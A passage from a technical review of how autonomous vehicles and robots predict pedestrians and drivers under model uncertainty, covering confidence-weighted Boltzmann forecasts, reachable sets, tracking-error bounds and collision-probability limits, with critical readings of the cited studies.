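| Planner's cost | 7.9% | 8.4% | 28% |
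| Time to collision | 13.7% | 17.3% | 15% |
| Worst-case reachability | 7.2% | 23.7% | 12% |
| Probability of the observed position | 24.5% | 45.9% | 6% |

Considering the planner's cost clearly helps, although most of the alarms are still false. The threshold from the formula was supposed to limit missed detections to 5%, but the detector missed 13.9% of the errors that people had labeled harmful. The best threshold corresponded to roughly the top 35% of predicted costs instead of the top 5%.

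The alarm can also miss an error when the forecast is so wide that almost no outcome counts as unusual, as happened in several of the missed cases. Lowering β would have the same effect. The alarm also comes only after the cost has risen, when the vehicle may have little time to react.

*Not All Errors Are Made Equal* (Nakamura, Tian and Bajcsy, 2024) measures the harm afterwards as regret, which is the reward of the best plan, given what the other road users actually did, minus the reward of the plan that the vehicle carried out. In one simulated scene, the vehicle expected a stopped truck to move off, changed lanes and crashed. In another, it swerved sharply to avoid traffic at an intersection. The crash had a regret of 11.4 and the swerve 11.7, so by this measure the crash was slightly less serious.

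Nakamura and colleagues replace rewards with probabilities to make scenes comparable. They apply the Boltzmann formula to the vehicle's own candidate plans and subtract the probability of the chosen plan from that of the best one. The crash then scores 0.56 and the swerve 0.34. The method also works for many planners that have no explicit reward, because they assign probabilities to plans directly.

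This version inherits the Boltzmann formula's sensitivity to similar options. Suppose the vehicle chose a plan worth 2 less than the best. If only one plan was better, the regret is 0.76. If ten plans were better, all equally good, the regret is only 0.09, even though the chosen plan is still worth 2 less than the best. Both versions of regret also assume that the other road users would have behaved the same whatever the vehicle did, which is doubtful in a merge.

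Regret can be calculated only after the fact, because it requires knowing what happened next, so it can't warn the car during the drive. It is useful for deciding which recordings to learn from. Nakamura and colleagues ran a planner in 96 simulated scenes and retrained its predictor on the 23% of the data with the highest regret. The planner then performed about as well as it did when they retrained the predictor on all the data.

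### After the alarm

An alarm is useful only if the designers have decided what the vehicle should do next. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025) recommend planning before deployment how the system will respond immediately, how the alarm's impact will be assessed and how the problem will be corrected later. They also distinguish situations missing from the training data from those outside the operating domain, which is the set of conditions for which the designers have argued that the system is safe. In most cities, a driver searching for a parking space belongs to the first group. A street where police are directing cars against the usual flow may belong to the second, in which case the safety argument would not apply even if the vehicle predicted one driver's behavior better.

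Widening the prediction is the quickest response, and it doesn't require knowing why the hypotheses failed. It works for the erratic driver, but if the wider forecast still assumes random steps, it doesn't work for a pedestrian walking steadily toward an unknown goal. If the pedestrian walks at 1.5 m/s and the forecast assumes a new random direction every half second, it places them about 2 m from their starting point after four seconds, when they are actually 6 m away.

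For that pedestrian, the planner could switch to a model that extrapolates from the current speed and direction. Such a model works without a known goal, but it fails as soon as the person turns. Bobu and colleagues suggest switching to a richer hypothesis space when confidence is low, which requires more data and computation. The planner could keep the richer space ready for busy junctions.

Adding a hypothesis is better when the behavior points to a specific goal, such as a doorway across the road. The forecast can then be narrow again, and the planner can still use Bayes' rule to reject the new goal if later steps do not fit. A goal chosen to fit the past steps will always fit them, so the planner should give it a low starting probability and judge it only on new observations. At the crossroads, if "going straight on" with β = 1 starts at 1% against nearly random driving with β = 0.1,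 it takes five more observations of going straight to become the more probable explanation.

Slowing down gives the planner more time whatever caused the alarm, so it is a good first response when the vehicle has space and cannot distinguish noise from a missing goal. It is also the most disruptive response to a false alarm, and stopping in the wrong place can be dangerous, as Cruise's 2022 crash in the middle of a left turn showed. Ordinary slowing should therefore begin well before a safety monitor has to override the planner.

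Saving the case for retraining takes little effort and can prevent the same error across a whole fleet, although it doesn't help in the current encounter. *Trends in Motion Prediction Toward Deployable and Generalizable Autonomy* (Wang, Lavoie and colleagues, 2025) describes a cycle in which the vehicle detects an unfamiliar situation, judges how serious it is, falls back to safer behavior if necessary and stores the data for retraining. Many stored cases will be false alarms, so engineers could review those with the highest regret first. They should also keep some cases with low regret, because a forecast that did no harm on an empty road could cause a crash in traffic.

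## Widening predictions and planning under a collision limit

A planner with a belief over β automatically widens its forecast when a road user does something its model rated unlikely. But to choose a path, the planner also needs the probabilities of the road user's positions several seconds ahead and a rule for how much risk to accept.

### From a belief over β to positions

The planner makes a separate forecast for each β. It starts with the road user's current position, which has probability 1. For the next time step, it takes every position x that the road user might occupy and every action u available there, and adds the probability of that combination to the position it leads to:

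P(x_next | β) = Σ P(x | β) · P(u | x, β), where the sum runs over every pair of x and u that leads to x_next.

Repeating this gives a forecast for each later step. Bajcsy then averages the forecasts, weighting each β by the current belief:

P(x) = Σ b(β) · P(x | β).

For example, a person on a row of 1 m squares can step forward, stand still or step back, with Q-values of 0, −1 and −2. With β = 3, the probabilities are about 0.950, 0.047 and 0.002, and with β = 0 they are one third each. After two steps, the person can be back on the starting square in three ways: forward then back, back then forward, or standing still twice. Their total probability is 0.007 with β = 3 and 0.33 with β = 0. If the planner assigns a probability of 70% to β = 3 and 30% to β = 0, the averaged probability is 0.105.

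The planner has to compute a complete forecast for each β and then average the forecasts, not the action probabilities. This gives a 1.1% probability that the person is three squares back after three steps, nearly all of it from β = 0. If the planner instead averages the action probabilities and applies that average at every step, the probability is only 0.1%, because this amounts to drawing a new β each time. A planner with a 1% limit would avoid the square in the first case and use it in the second.

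### Grids and particles

This calculation quickly becomes slow on a grid. Lu and colleagues count the operations by multiplying the numbers of time steps, β values, goals and actions. With 10 steps, 5 values of β, 10 goals and 96 actions, that is 48,000 operations. A full grid method repeats the work for every square the person might be in, so a grid of 50 by 50 squares could require 120 million. Halving the width of the squares quadruples that number.

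Lu and colleagues instead simulate 8,192 copies of the person, called particles. For each particle, the program draws one pair of a goal and a β from the current belief and keeps it for the whole forecast. At every step, it draws an action for each particle from the Boltzmann formula and moves the particle. It then counts how many particles are in each square at each future time and smooths the counts slightly to fill gaps. The particles never snap to the grid, so rounding errors do not build up from step to step.

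The particles do not affect each other, so the method is well suited to a graphics processor. The table shows how many seconds a forecast for one person took.

| Hardware and program | 2 steps | 10 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary processor | 0.130 | 2.493 |
| Ordinary processor, compiled | 0.050 | 0.229 |
| Graphics processor | 2.826 | 3.253 |
| Graphics processor, compiled | 0.007 | 0.008 |

The last entry corresponds to about 125 forecasts a second. The paper's headline 300-fold speedup is relative to the uncompiled program on an ordinary processor. Compiling the program into optimized machine code makes it 11 times faster on that processor, and running it on the graphics processor makes it about 29 times faster again. All four rows use particles, so the table does not show how much faster the method is than a grid.

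Particles also introduce sampling error. If the true probability of a collision at some point is 1%, about 82 of the 8,192 particles will be in the collision region, give or take 9, so the estimate will usually be between 0.8% and 1.2%. That is accurate enough for a 1% limit, but 8,192 particles are too few for a limit of 1 in 100,000, because at that probability more than nine forecasts in ten would have no particle in the region.

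### A bound on the vehicle's own error

The vehicle's own position is uncertain too. To find paths quickly, a planner usually treats the vehicle as a point that can change direction instantly, which a real vehicle cannot do. Suppose the planned point is moving east at 0.5 m/s and suddenly switches to moving west at the same speed. A vehicle following it that can accelerate at 2 m/s² needs half a second to match the new velocity, and by then it is 0.25 m from the planned point.

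Herbert, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *FaSTrack*, calculated the largest such error in advance by treating the problem as a chase. The vehicle tries to stay close to the planned point, while the point tries to escape and the wind pushes the vehicle in the worst direction. The value of this game is

V(r) = max over plans and winds, min over controls, of the largest distance reached over time,

where r is the vehicle's state relative to the planned point. The smallest value of V is the tracking error bound: a vehicle that starts in the corresponding state can always stay within that distance. Because V depends only on r, the same bound holds for every path the planner might choose.

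The calculation also produces a table of the best control for each r. While the vehicle is well inside the bound, it can use any controller, for instance one that saves energy. At the edge, it has to switch to the control from the table. The planner needs only the size of the bound, and it enlarges every obstacle by that amount.

Herbert and colleagues applied this to a simulated quadcopter, whose motion they described with ten variables. The planned point moved at up to 0.5 m/s in each direction and the wind reached 0.1 m/s. The bound was 0.81 m in each direction, which is large for such a slow aircraft, partly because it allows for a planned point that moves to get away from the vehicle, as a real planner would not do. Looking up the control took about 5 milliseconds.

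A later and fuller paper, *FaSTrack* (2021), includes a simulated car. It does not establish which pairs of vehicle and planning models have a finite bound, and it does not cover sensor errors. The guarantee also depends on the assumed disturbances, so an unexpected patch of ice could push a car outside its bound, and wind stronger than assumed could do the same to the quadcopter.

### The 1% limit

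Fisac and colleagues combined this worst-case bound for the robot with a probabilistic forecast for the person. They counted a collision whenever their quadcopter was inside a 0.3 m square centered on the person, at any height. Since the quadcopter can be anywhere within its tracking bound, the planner has to enlarge that square. For example, if the bound is a box 0.5 m wide, the collision region becomes 0.8 m wide and covers about seven times the area.

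For each point on a possible path, the planner adds up the predicted probability that the person will be anywhere they could be hit at that moment, allowing for the worst tracking error. If the total is above 1%, the planner rejects the point and every path that continues from it. If the forecast is right, the total may overstate the risk at that moment but can't understate it, because it includes positions where the person would be hit only if the tracking error were at its worst.

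Model confidence therefore directly affects the path. Suppose a person is walking parallel to the planned path, and the collision region contains 0.2% of the forecast probability at β = 10 and 6% at β = 0.05. If the belief in β = 0.05 is 10%, the averaged risk is 0.78% and the planner keeps the path. If the belief rises to 20%, the risk is 1.36% and the planner must find another path.

A limit of 1% is reasonable for a demonstration with a small quadcopter, but much too high for traffic. A vehicle that accepted a true risk of 1% in each of 1,000 encounters would have about ten collisions. Fisac and colleagues leave the choice of limit to the system's designers, since a stricter limit makes it harder to find any path. It also depends more on the outer edges of the forecast, where the human model is least reliable.

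### From single moments to the whole path

A planner that checks each moment separately still does not know the risk of the whole path, which lies between two bounds:

largest P_t ≤ P_path ≤ Σ P_t,

where P_t is the collision probability at moment t. Suppose three moments have a probability of 1% each. If the only danger is that the person stops in the way and stays there, the same 1% of possible futures leads to a collision at all three moments, and the risk of the path is 1%. If the person could instead cross the path at three different times, and each crossing has a probability of 1%, the risk is 3%. Independent moments would give 2.97%. With 20 moments at 1%, the risk could be anywhere from 1% to 20%.

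Fisac and colleagues use the largest single-moment probability of collision. They reject treating the moments as independent as unrealistic and overly conservative, because someone who is out of the way now will probably still be out of the way a tenth of a second later. They acknowledge that their choice can underestimate the risk, but argue that constant replanning compensates, since the robot can change its path if the risk rises.

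That argument works well for a slow quadcopter that can hover, but less well for a car halfway through a left turn, which may have no safe alternative by the time the forecast changes. The 1% limit therefore does not guarantee that at most 1% of paths end in a collision, even if the human model is exactly right. In the later journal version of this work, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues describe the paths as collision-free with the chosen probability only "to a good approximation".

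Adding up the probabilities would be safe but often far too cautious, and the total depends on how finely the planner divides time. Checking twice as many moments roughly doubles the sum without changing the real risk much. Using the particles directly would be better. Each particle is a complete possible walk, so the share of particles that enter the collision region at least once directly estimates the path's risk. Lu and colleagues do not calculate this share, because they convert the particles into a separate grid for each moment, which no longer shows which positions belong to the same walk. Keeping the walks would take more computation, since the planner would have to compare every candidate path with thousands of them.

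### Forty-eight recorded walks

To test whether adapting β helps, Fisac and colleagues recorded 48 walks by 16 people in a laboratory. They then replayed each walk next to a simulated quadcopter flying to its own goal. The quadcopter either inferred β as it flew or kept it fixed at 0.05 or 10. For a 1 m step, β = 0.05 makes walking toward the goal only 1.1 times as likely as walking away, while β = 10 makes it about 485 million times as likely.

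In the first of three settings, people walked straight to a goal that the quadcopter's model included. In the second, they had to walk around a coffee spill that was missing from the model. In the third, they walked in a triangle, to two known goals and then back to the start, which was not one of the model's goals. The researchers measured the quadcopter's travel time and its smallest distance from the person.

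| Setting | Smallest distance | Travel time |
|---|---|---|
| Complete model | Similar for all three | Similar for all three |
| Unmodeled spill | Larger with inferred β | Shorter with inferred β |
| Unmodeled goal | Similar for all three | Several seconds shorter with inferred β |

The result for the complete model suggests that adapting β does little harm when the model is right. The quadcopter's confidence in the model starts low and rises as the person walks directly to the goal. In the spill setting, adaptation improved both measures. The paper concludes that inferring β gives safer and more efficient paths when obstacles or goals are unmodeled, but in the goal setting only travel time improved.

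In the spill setting, the quadcopter came closer to people with β = 0.05 than with inferred β. This is surprising because a low β is supposed to be the cautious choice. Fisac and colleagues do not explain the result. One possible reason is that a forecast of nearly random steps underestimates how far a person gets by walking steadily around the spill.

Both fixed values in the comparison are extreme, so the experiment cannot show whether inferring β is better than a well-chosen fixed value such as 1. The experiment also differs from driving. The quadcopter's planned speed was at most 0.25 m/s in each direction, a quarter of the assumed walking speed, whereas a car is faster than a pedestrian and takes longer to stop.

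The recorded walkers also could not react to the quadcopter. A person walking near it might have stepped aside, increasing the distance, or hesitated and come closer. Replaying the walks makes the comparison fair, because every version of the planner is tested on the same movements, but it also matches the planner's assumption that people ignore the robot. The researchers also flew a real quadcopter around a person, but only as a demonstration.

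### Several people at once

A planner that considered every combination of people's positions would soon run out of memory. If each person can be in 1,000 positions, two people have a million combinations and four have a trillion, as Bajcsy illustrates in slides for a 2019 workshop. Bajcsy, Herbert and colleagues (2018), in *A Scalable Framework For Real-Time Multi-Robot, Multi-Human Collision Avoidance*, avoid this by keeping a separate forecast for each person. At each moment, they combine the collision probabilities as if the people moved independently:

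P = 1 − (1 − P₁)(1 − P₂)…(1 − P_N).

If two people each have a 0.6% probability of collision at a point, the combined probability is 1.196%, so a planner with a 1% limit rejects a point that it would accept with either person alone.

People do not move independently, especially when they walk together or avoid each other. The formula is still a cautious way to combine small probabilities, because the true total can never exceed their sum, which is 1.2% here. The greater danger is that each person's forecast is wrong because it ignores the others. Bajcsy and colleagues expect β to compensate for this, because the model fits people less well when they move around each other, which widens their forecasts.

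In a test with two real quadcopters and two people who had to walk around each other, the forecasts widened as the people met. One quadcopter waited for a person to pass, and both continued once the people had separated. A larger simulation had five robots and ten people in an area of 25 by 20 m. Artificial forces, which the human model did not include, pushed the simulated people away from each other and from the robots. All five robots reached their goals in 98 seconds. Forecasting two seconds ahead took about 0.15 seconds per person, and planning took about 0.23 seconds per robot. The tests included no comparison with fixed β, so they show that the system can run with this many people, but not how much adaptation contributed to safety.

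The robots avoid each other by planning in a fixed order of priority. The first robot shares its path and tracking error bound, the second plans around them, and so on. This works for one operator's fleet with a fast and reliable network. Automated vehicles from different companies would first need an agreed order of priority and would have to share their plans.

Lu and colleagues tested their particle method with a wheeled robot in a 9.6 by 5.4 m room, where up to five people walked to randomly chosen goals. Each forecast covered the next three seconds. With five people and 21 possible goals, the system made 11 sets of forecasts a second, and the robot averaged 0.7 m/s. With two people, eight goals and a different planner, it made 45 sets a second, and the robot reached 1.1 m/s.

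Several choices in these tests made the robot less cautious. The planner added a large penalty for points with a collision probability of 10% or more, instead of rejecting every point above 1%. It also combined the forecasts by taking the highest probability in each square. If two people each have an 8% chance of being in a square, this gives 8%, which is below the 10% threshold, while the independence formula gives 15.4%. If the first planner found no collision-free path within a tenth of a second, the robot kept its previous path, even if the new forecast made it unsafe.

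The robot was still too cautious around groups because the forecasts filled most of the free space. The researchers therefore ruled out fast walking for anyone who was standing still. This narrows the forecasts a lot, but on a road they would miss a waiting pedestrian who suddenly runs across. People also often changed their movements in response to the robot. The researchers did not count these reactions or the near misses, or compare the method with a slower one, so it is unclear how much the extra speed improved safety.

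### How far a low-β forecast spreads

Faster computation does not remove the main weakness of widening a forecast through β. Suppose a person walks at 1 m/s, and the forecast with β = 0 picks a new random direction every 0.1 seconds, independently of the last one. Each step has length s = 0.1 m. As the directions are independent, the average squared distance from the start after n steps is simply n·s². Three seconds contain 30 steps, so the root-mean-square distance is

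0.1 × √30 ≈ 0.55 m.

A person who walks steadily in a direction that the model leaves out covers 3 m in the same time. About 99% of the random walks end within 1.2 m of the start, so the forecast gives almost no probability to the place where this person will be. After about half a second, the person is already farther from the start than 99% of the random walks.

The width also depends on the time step, which has nothing to do with the person. For walking speed v, forecast length T and time step Δt, the root-mean-square distance is v√(T·Δt).

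| Time step | Random steps in 3 seconds | Root-mean-square distance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 s | 30 | 0.55 m |
| 0.5 s | 6 | 1.22 m |
| 1 s | 3 | 1.73 m |
| 3 s | 1 | 3.00 m |

When the model fits, shorter time steps are an advantage of fast computation, as Lu and colleagues say, because they give a more detailed forecast. When the model does not fit and β is close to zero, shorter steps make the forecast narrower just when it should be wide. Lu and colleagues used half-second steps in their robot tests, which limits this effect but does not remove it.

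One remedy is to let each low-β particle choose a direction once and keep it. After three seconds, all the particles are on a circle with a radius of 3 m. A collision region 0.8 m wide on that circle contains about 4% of them, so a planner with a 1% limit would avoid it. But this forecast assigns no probability to the inside of the circle, where the person will be if they turn or stop.

Spreading the probability evenly over the whole disk fails for a different reason. The disk's area grows with the square of time, so after about 4.5 seconds the same 0.8 m region contains less than 1% of the probability wherever it is, and the planner would accept every point, including those the person is walking toward. A car's collision region is much larger, perhaps 12.5 m², so for a pedestrian at this speed the problem would begin only after about 20 seconds. Lowering the limit from 1% to 0.1% would delay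 the problem further, but until then the planner would have to avoid nearly the whole disk.

Each of these forecasts divides a total probability of 1 among the places a person might go, so making one place more likely makes another less likely. Bajcsy compares the positions above the 1% limit with the person's forward reachable set, which always contains them. For someone who can walk in any direction at 1 m/s, the set after three seconds is a full disk of radius 3 m. It covers the person whether they walk steadily, turn or stop, and the planner doesn't have to estimate how likely each of these is.

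## Predicting the set of positions a road user can reach

The disk around the pedestrian is easy to draw because a person on foot can turn on the spot. A car cannot, so the positions it can reach depend on its speed, its heading and how hard it can brake, accelerate and steer. Bajcsy's definition of the forward reachable set, K(τ), covers both. The set contains every state the road user can reach from the current state in τ seconds through some sequence of allowed actions, however strange that sequence would be.

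### Following the edge of the set

Checking the sequences one at a time is hopeless, since nine actions and ten steps already give about 3.5 billion of them. Hamilton-Jacobi reachability instead follows the edge of the set as it moves. It uses a function V(τ, x) that is negative inside the set, zero on its edge and positive outside. At τ = 0, V describes a small region around the measured state. From then on it obeys

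∂V/∂τ + max ∇V · f(x, u) = 0, with the maximum taken over all allowed actions u,

where f(x, u) is the rate at which action u changes the state. At the edge, the gradient ∇V points outward, so the maximum selects the action that carries the road user outward fastest. V falls at that rate, which pushes the edge outward.

For a pedestrian who can walk at speed v in any direction, the maximum is v‖∇V‖. If the starting region is a disk of radius r, V starts as ‖x‖ − r, and the solution near the edge is V = ‖x‖ − r − vτ. This is zero on a circle of radius r + vτ, which is the boundary of the growing disk from the earlier example, enlarged by r to account for uncertainty in the measured position.

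For a car, a computer usually has to solve the equation on a grid. With 50 values per variable, the grid has 2,500 points for position alone, 6.25 million for position, heading and speed, and more than 15 billion for six variables.

### Why the full set soon covers the road

Suppose an oncoming car is traveling at 50 km/h and can brake at 8 m/s² or accelerate at 3 m/s². Three seconds later it may have stopped after 12 m or covered 55 m. If it can also accelerate sideways at 4 m/s², it could move a lane width of 3.5 m to the side in 1.3 seconds. A planner that avoids every position the car could reach can hardly ever pass oncoming traffic on a two-lane road.

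A path outside the set is guaranteed to be collision-free if the measured state and the limits on the actions are correct, but such a path often does not exist. The method is also stricter than necessary because it ignores the vehicle's ability to react later. A backward reachable tube accounts for this ability.

The Boltzmann formula gives every available action some probability, whatever the value of β, so a planner that avoided every position with a probability above zero would still avoid the full set. To get a smaller set, the planner has to rule out some actions.

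### Keeping only the likely actions

Bansal and colleagues use the human model for this one purpose. Their predictor keeps the actions

U(z) = {u : P(u | z) ≥ δ},

where z combines the road user's state with the planner's current belief, and δ is a threshold that the designer chooses. It then computes a reachable set from the kept actions as if they were all equally likely.

At the crossroads with β = 1 and a threshold of δ = 0.05, the predictor retains two actions, turning right and going straight, and drops only stopping. A car that goes straight five times in a row therefore stays inside the predicted set, although the model gives that sequence a probability of only about 0.00002. This avoids the weakness of low-β forecasts, in which random steps cancel out. But a badly overconfident model can still exclude the dangerous action. At β = 5, the predictor drops going straight because its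 probability is 0.00005, far below the threshold.

In the paper's running example, a pedestrian is walking to one of two goals, and the heading follows a normal distribution around the direction of the goal with a standard deviation of 45°. If the goals lie 45° to the left and right, the predictor keeps these headings:

| Belief in the left goal | δ = 0.02 | δ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 147° left to 147° right | 78° left to 78° right |
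| 90% | 158° left to 109° right | 103° left to 21° right |

With the low threshold, the prediction hardly depends on the belief. This protects against a wrong prior but excludes little more than walking backwards. With the high threshold and a 90% belief in one goal, the prediction excludes walking directly to the other. Headings are continuous, so the threshold δ here is a probability density per radian.

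### Letting the belief evolve

The simplest version of this method would choose the allowed actions once, from the current belief, and reuse them at every future step. Bajcsy points out that this would model a person as picking a new goal at random at each step, which is the same mistake as drawing a new β each time.

In the example with even belief and δ = 0.2, one step directly toward the left goal is e² ≈ 7.4 times as likely under that goal as under the other, so it would raise the belief in the left goal to 88%. The density of heading for the right goal would then fall from 0.29 to 0.12, which is below the threshold, so turning toward the right goal is no longer allowed along this imagined path. If the path goes straight ahead instead, the belief stays even and turning toward either goal is still allowed.

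The predictor therefore treats the belief as part of the state and computes how it would change along every path. In continuous time, the belief b in each goal follows

db/dt = ν(b_new − b) + k(b),

where b_new is the result of Bayes' rule, ν is the number of observations per second, and k describes how people change their minds without any new evidence. With two goals, the state has three variables: two for the position and one for the belief. The predictor solves the Hamilton-Jacobi equation for all three and then keeps only the positions.

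The resulting set is guaranteed to contain every position the person can reach through actions that are likely enough under their true goal, provided that all those actions are also likely enough under the planner's belief. This condition can hold even when the belief's exact probabilities are wrong. It fails when the person does something that has a probability below δ under that belief.

Each additional goal adds a variable, so computation grows exponentially with the number of goals. Bajcsy reports an advantage when people may change goals on the way, because the Bayesian predictor used for comparison tracked every possible sequence of goals and became too slow for forecasts longer than 1.8 seconds. But a Bayesian predictor does not need to track every sequence if the next goal depends only on the current one. It can store one probability for each pair of position and goal, and computation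 then grows only in proportion to the length of the forecast.

### Comparisons with the full set and a Bayesian forecast

Bansal and colleagues simulated a person who walks straight ahead to a goal midway between the two modeled goals. The person's steps fit both modeled goals equally well, so the Bayesian forecast splits in two. Random deviations in heading largely cancel out over several steps, which concentrates each half of the forecast around its goal and leaves too little probability in the middle. The robot that relied on this forecast collided with the person, while the robot that used the restricted set passed safely.

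The researchers repeated the scenario with a real person and a TurtleBot 2, a small wheeled robot. The robot collided again when it used the Bayesian forecast. When it used the full reachable set, it swerved so far that it left the test area. With the restricted set, it corrected its course early and reached its goal. The test demonstrates the mechanism in one staged scenario, in which a motion-capture system measured the person's position 200 times a second.

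Bajcsy's later simulations measured how often the person's true future path stayed inside the prediction, and how much of the full reachable set the prediction filled. The simulated people walked toward a modeled goal with five levels of noise, from perfectly straight to completely random, and from seven starting points at each level. With δ = 0.02, the restricted set filled about 45% of the full set, roughly twice as much as the Bayesian prediction did, and its accuracy stayed high at every noise level.

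Further tests used seven unmodeled goals and seven unmodeled obstacles. The Bayesian prediction lost accuracy as people deviated more from the model, while the restricted set remained more accurate. An obstacle was especially misleading when it forced the person to start out toward the wrong goal, because the belief in that goal then rose sharply.

Part of this advantage may come from predicting a larger area. The tests did not include a Bayesian forecast widened to the same size, or one that estimates β while driving. Bajcsy suggests that future work combine restricted sets with such a confidence estimate.

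### Learning the action set from recent motion

A planner can also restrict the actions without any model of goals. *Uncertainty-Aware Decision-Making and Planning for Autonomous Forced Merging* (2024) predicts a car's reachable set R one step at a time with the formula

R_next = (A·R ⊕ B·U) ∩ X.

The matrix A moves every state in R forward by one step, and B converts each action in U into a change of state. The symbol ⊕ adds every such change to every state, and the intersection with X removes inadmissible states, such as those above a speed limit. If U contains all possible actions, the result is the full reachable set. The planner instead uses a smaller U that it has estimated.

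Carrizosa-Rendon, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Behavior-Aware Online Prediction of Obstacle Occupancy using Zonotopes*, estimated such a set from a car's last five observed actions. A filter infers the car's acceleration and the curvature of its path from noisy positions and speeds. A zonotope is a symmetric shape built by adding line segments together, which makes it quick to compute with. An optimization fits a compact zonotope around the five estimates, and the program then enlarges it slightly.

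In a 30-second simulated drive, 89% of the predicted sets contained the car's later position. The rate was 100% up to 0.4 seconds ahead, 91% at one second and 77% at two seconds. Most misses occurred when the car began a new maneuver, which is when a warning matters most. Carrizosa-Rendon and colleagues do not consider these misses critical, because the planner updates its predictions before the car gets that far. That is reasonable if the planner's vehicle can still stop, but not if it has already begun to turn across the car's path.

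### Recovering from a wrong prior

The calculation behind the earlier detection times can also show how long a planner needs to correct a wrong prior. Bansal and colleagues applied it to a person who either walks straight ahead, with a standard deviation of 0.1 radians (about 6°), or picks directions at random. The planner starts out 90% sure that the person is walking randomly, but the person is walking straight. If the person takes only steps that are likely for someone walking straight, the planner becomes 90% sure of straight walking after 3.2 to 11.2 seconds.

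The equation for the belief explains this range. If every observation is R times as likely under the true hypothesis as under the false one, and nobody changes their mind, raising the belief from 10% to 90% takes

T = (1/ν)(ln 9 + ln 81/(R − 1)).

A heading of zero has R ≈ 25, which gives T ≈ 2.4/ν. The threshold in the example allows headings up to about 13° off, where R is 1.9 and T is about three times as long. The paper gives 15° as the slowest heading, but under its formulas, headings beyond 14.5° fit random walking better, so the planner would never regain confidence in its model of a person who kept veering by 15°. A planner can therefore stay too cautious for a long time around someone whose behavior is only slightly unusual.

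An overconfident prior is more dangerous. Bajcsy and colleagues ran their left-turn simulations with priors that favored one of the oncoming driver's goals. When the automated car branched after a third of a second, the cars stayed 0.19 m apart on average if the prior favored the true goal, and overlapped by 1.55 m if it favored the false one. When the car waited for the calculated worst-case time, the gaps were 0.58 m and 0.54 m, respectively. A wrong prior then reduced the car's progress rather than its safety, leaving it 5.25 m from its goal instead of 2.33 m.

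The choice of prior also matters for planners that learn reward weights. In a simulated bookstore, a planner that first assumed a weight of 0.9 on avoiding obstacles needed at least 4.7 seconds to learn that the true weight was 0.1. Starting from 0.25, it could learn any other weight in under 2.2 seconds. The person had to walk around shelves to reach the goal, so at first even someone who cared only about the goal seemed to be avoiding obstacles.

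### Adding confidence to a neural predictor

The methods so far use small models with a few goals. Nakamura and Bansal, in *Online Update of Safety Assurances Using Confidence-Based Predictions*, apply reachable sets to Trajectron++, a neural network from 2020 that predicts a normal distribution over a driver's acceleration and steering rate. They divide the distribution's covariance by β:

u ~ N(μ, Σ/β), with β between 0.03 and 1.

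The prediction is unchanged at β = 1, and its standard deviation is 1/√0.03 ≈ 5.8 times as large at β = 0.03. After each observed action, the planner updates the probability it assigns to each of these two extremes, then sets β to their average, weighted by those probabilities.

A normal distribution gives every action a nonzero density, so the planner keeps only an interval around the mean for each control. It then needs the forward reachable tube, which contains every position the driver could reach within the next three seconds using actions in these intervals. Computing the tube by solving the Hamilton-Jacobi equation after every update would be too slow, so Nakamura and Bansal add the car's starting speed and the ends of the intervals to the state as constants and solve the equation once, in advance, for all their values.

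The resulting problem has 14 dimensions, but grid methods can typically handle only about six. Nakamura and Bansal use DeepReach, which trains a neural network to satisfy the equation without a grid. During the drive, looking up the tube for the current β and checking it for collisions takes 0.0037 seconds on average. The trained network only approximates the true solution, so the predicted tube can be too small or too large.

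The researchers tested the method on two scenes from nuScenes, a dataset of recorded city driving. The automated car approached an intersection at 21 m/s (76 km/h) and could only brake. In one scene, a driver began a U-turn from a standstill in the rightmost lane. In the other, a driver failed to yield at a stop sign while nearby cars stayed still, which led the network to wrongly predict that this car would stay still too.

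| Scene | Danger detected with confidence | Danger detected without confidence |
|---|---|---|
| U-turn | 52.46 m before the stop line | 10.49 m |
| Stop sign | 47.8 m before the stop line | 5.83 m |

With the confidence estimate, the car stopped before the line in both scenes, braking at 4.2 and 4.61 m/s². Without it, the car braked at its limit of 10 m/s² and still collided. One caption in the paper gives 37.3 m for the stop sign, but the reported braking rate fits 47.8 m.

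In both scenes, the warning came about two seconds earlier. At 21 m/s, a car that brakes at 10 m/s² needs 22 m to stop, so a warning only 0.6 seconds earlier would have been enough in the first scene, and 0.8 seconds earlier in the second.

The evidence is still thin. Nakamura and Bansal chose two scenes of a kind rare in the dataset, where they expected the network to predict poorly. They also adjusted the lowest β by hand until both scenes ended safely without too much caution, so the results do not show how that setting would perform elsewhere. Two scenes are too few to estimate how often the car would brake unnecessarily. Newer predictors may also fail in different situations.

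The predicted tubes are also far from worst case. The researchers cut each distribution to an interval that contains only 7.5% of the probability. For a normal distribution, this interval extends about 0.09 standard deviations to either side of the mean. The interval is widest at β = 0.03, where it extends about 0.54 times the original standard deviation to either side. If the original prediction were exactly right, the driver's acceleration at a given moment would be inside this widest interval only 41% of the time.

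Such narrow intervals can still give useful tubes, because the calculation lets the driver hold the most extreme allowed action for the full three seconds. If the acceleration originally has a standard deviation of 1 m/s², holding it at the edge of the interval shifts the car by 0.4 m at full confidence and 2.4 m at the lowest. An interval with 95% of the probability would allow a shift of 8.8 m at full confidence. Nakamura and Bansal chose the 7.5% to match the size of predictions that the network's developers had obtained by random sampling, and warn that larger values may be too conservative. The tube is therefore a forecast that widens quickly when the network errs, and a driver can leave it without doing anything extreme.

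### Computing only the direction that matters

Another way to save time is to ask only how far a road user could move toward the vehicle. Das and Ornik (2026), in *Fast Direction-Conditioned Reachability for Motion Prediction Under Model Uncertainty*, do this for cars whose response to the controls is not known exactly. The distance that a set S extends in direction d is its support function,

ρ(d) = max d · x, over all x in S.

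The usual approach encloses the reachable sets of every model the car might follow. Das and Ornik instead look for the model whose reachable set extends farthest in the direction d, and compute only that set. They first choose the matrix that describes how the state evolves, then the one that describes the effect of the controls. This is faster than choosing both together, but it may miss the pair that reaches farthest.

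In simulations of a small car with a wheelbase of 0.42 m, this method took 0.154 seconds, compared with 0.457 seconds for the full calculation. The result fell short by at most 4.8% along each of the five directions reported. The program has to start again for each new direction, so it is faster than the full calculation only for one or two directions. In a test with two other cars, both predictions fit into the 0.4 seconds between updates, but a third would not have.

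The smaller set is risky when the planner uses it to plan a detour around the other car. The direction d points from the other car to the vehicle's current position, but a detour goes to one side, where the set may be much too small. Das and Ornik state that the set does not enclose all possible motions, and they present the free space this leaves as an advantage. The simulated vehicle completed its detours. A planner could still guard against motions the set misses by also checking the direction toward each point where its new path comes close to the other car.

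### Assuming that drivers obey the rules

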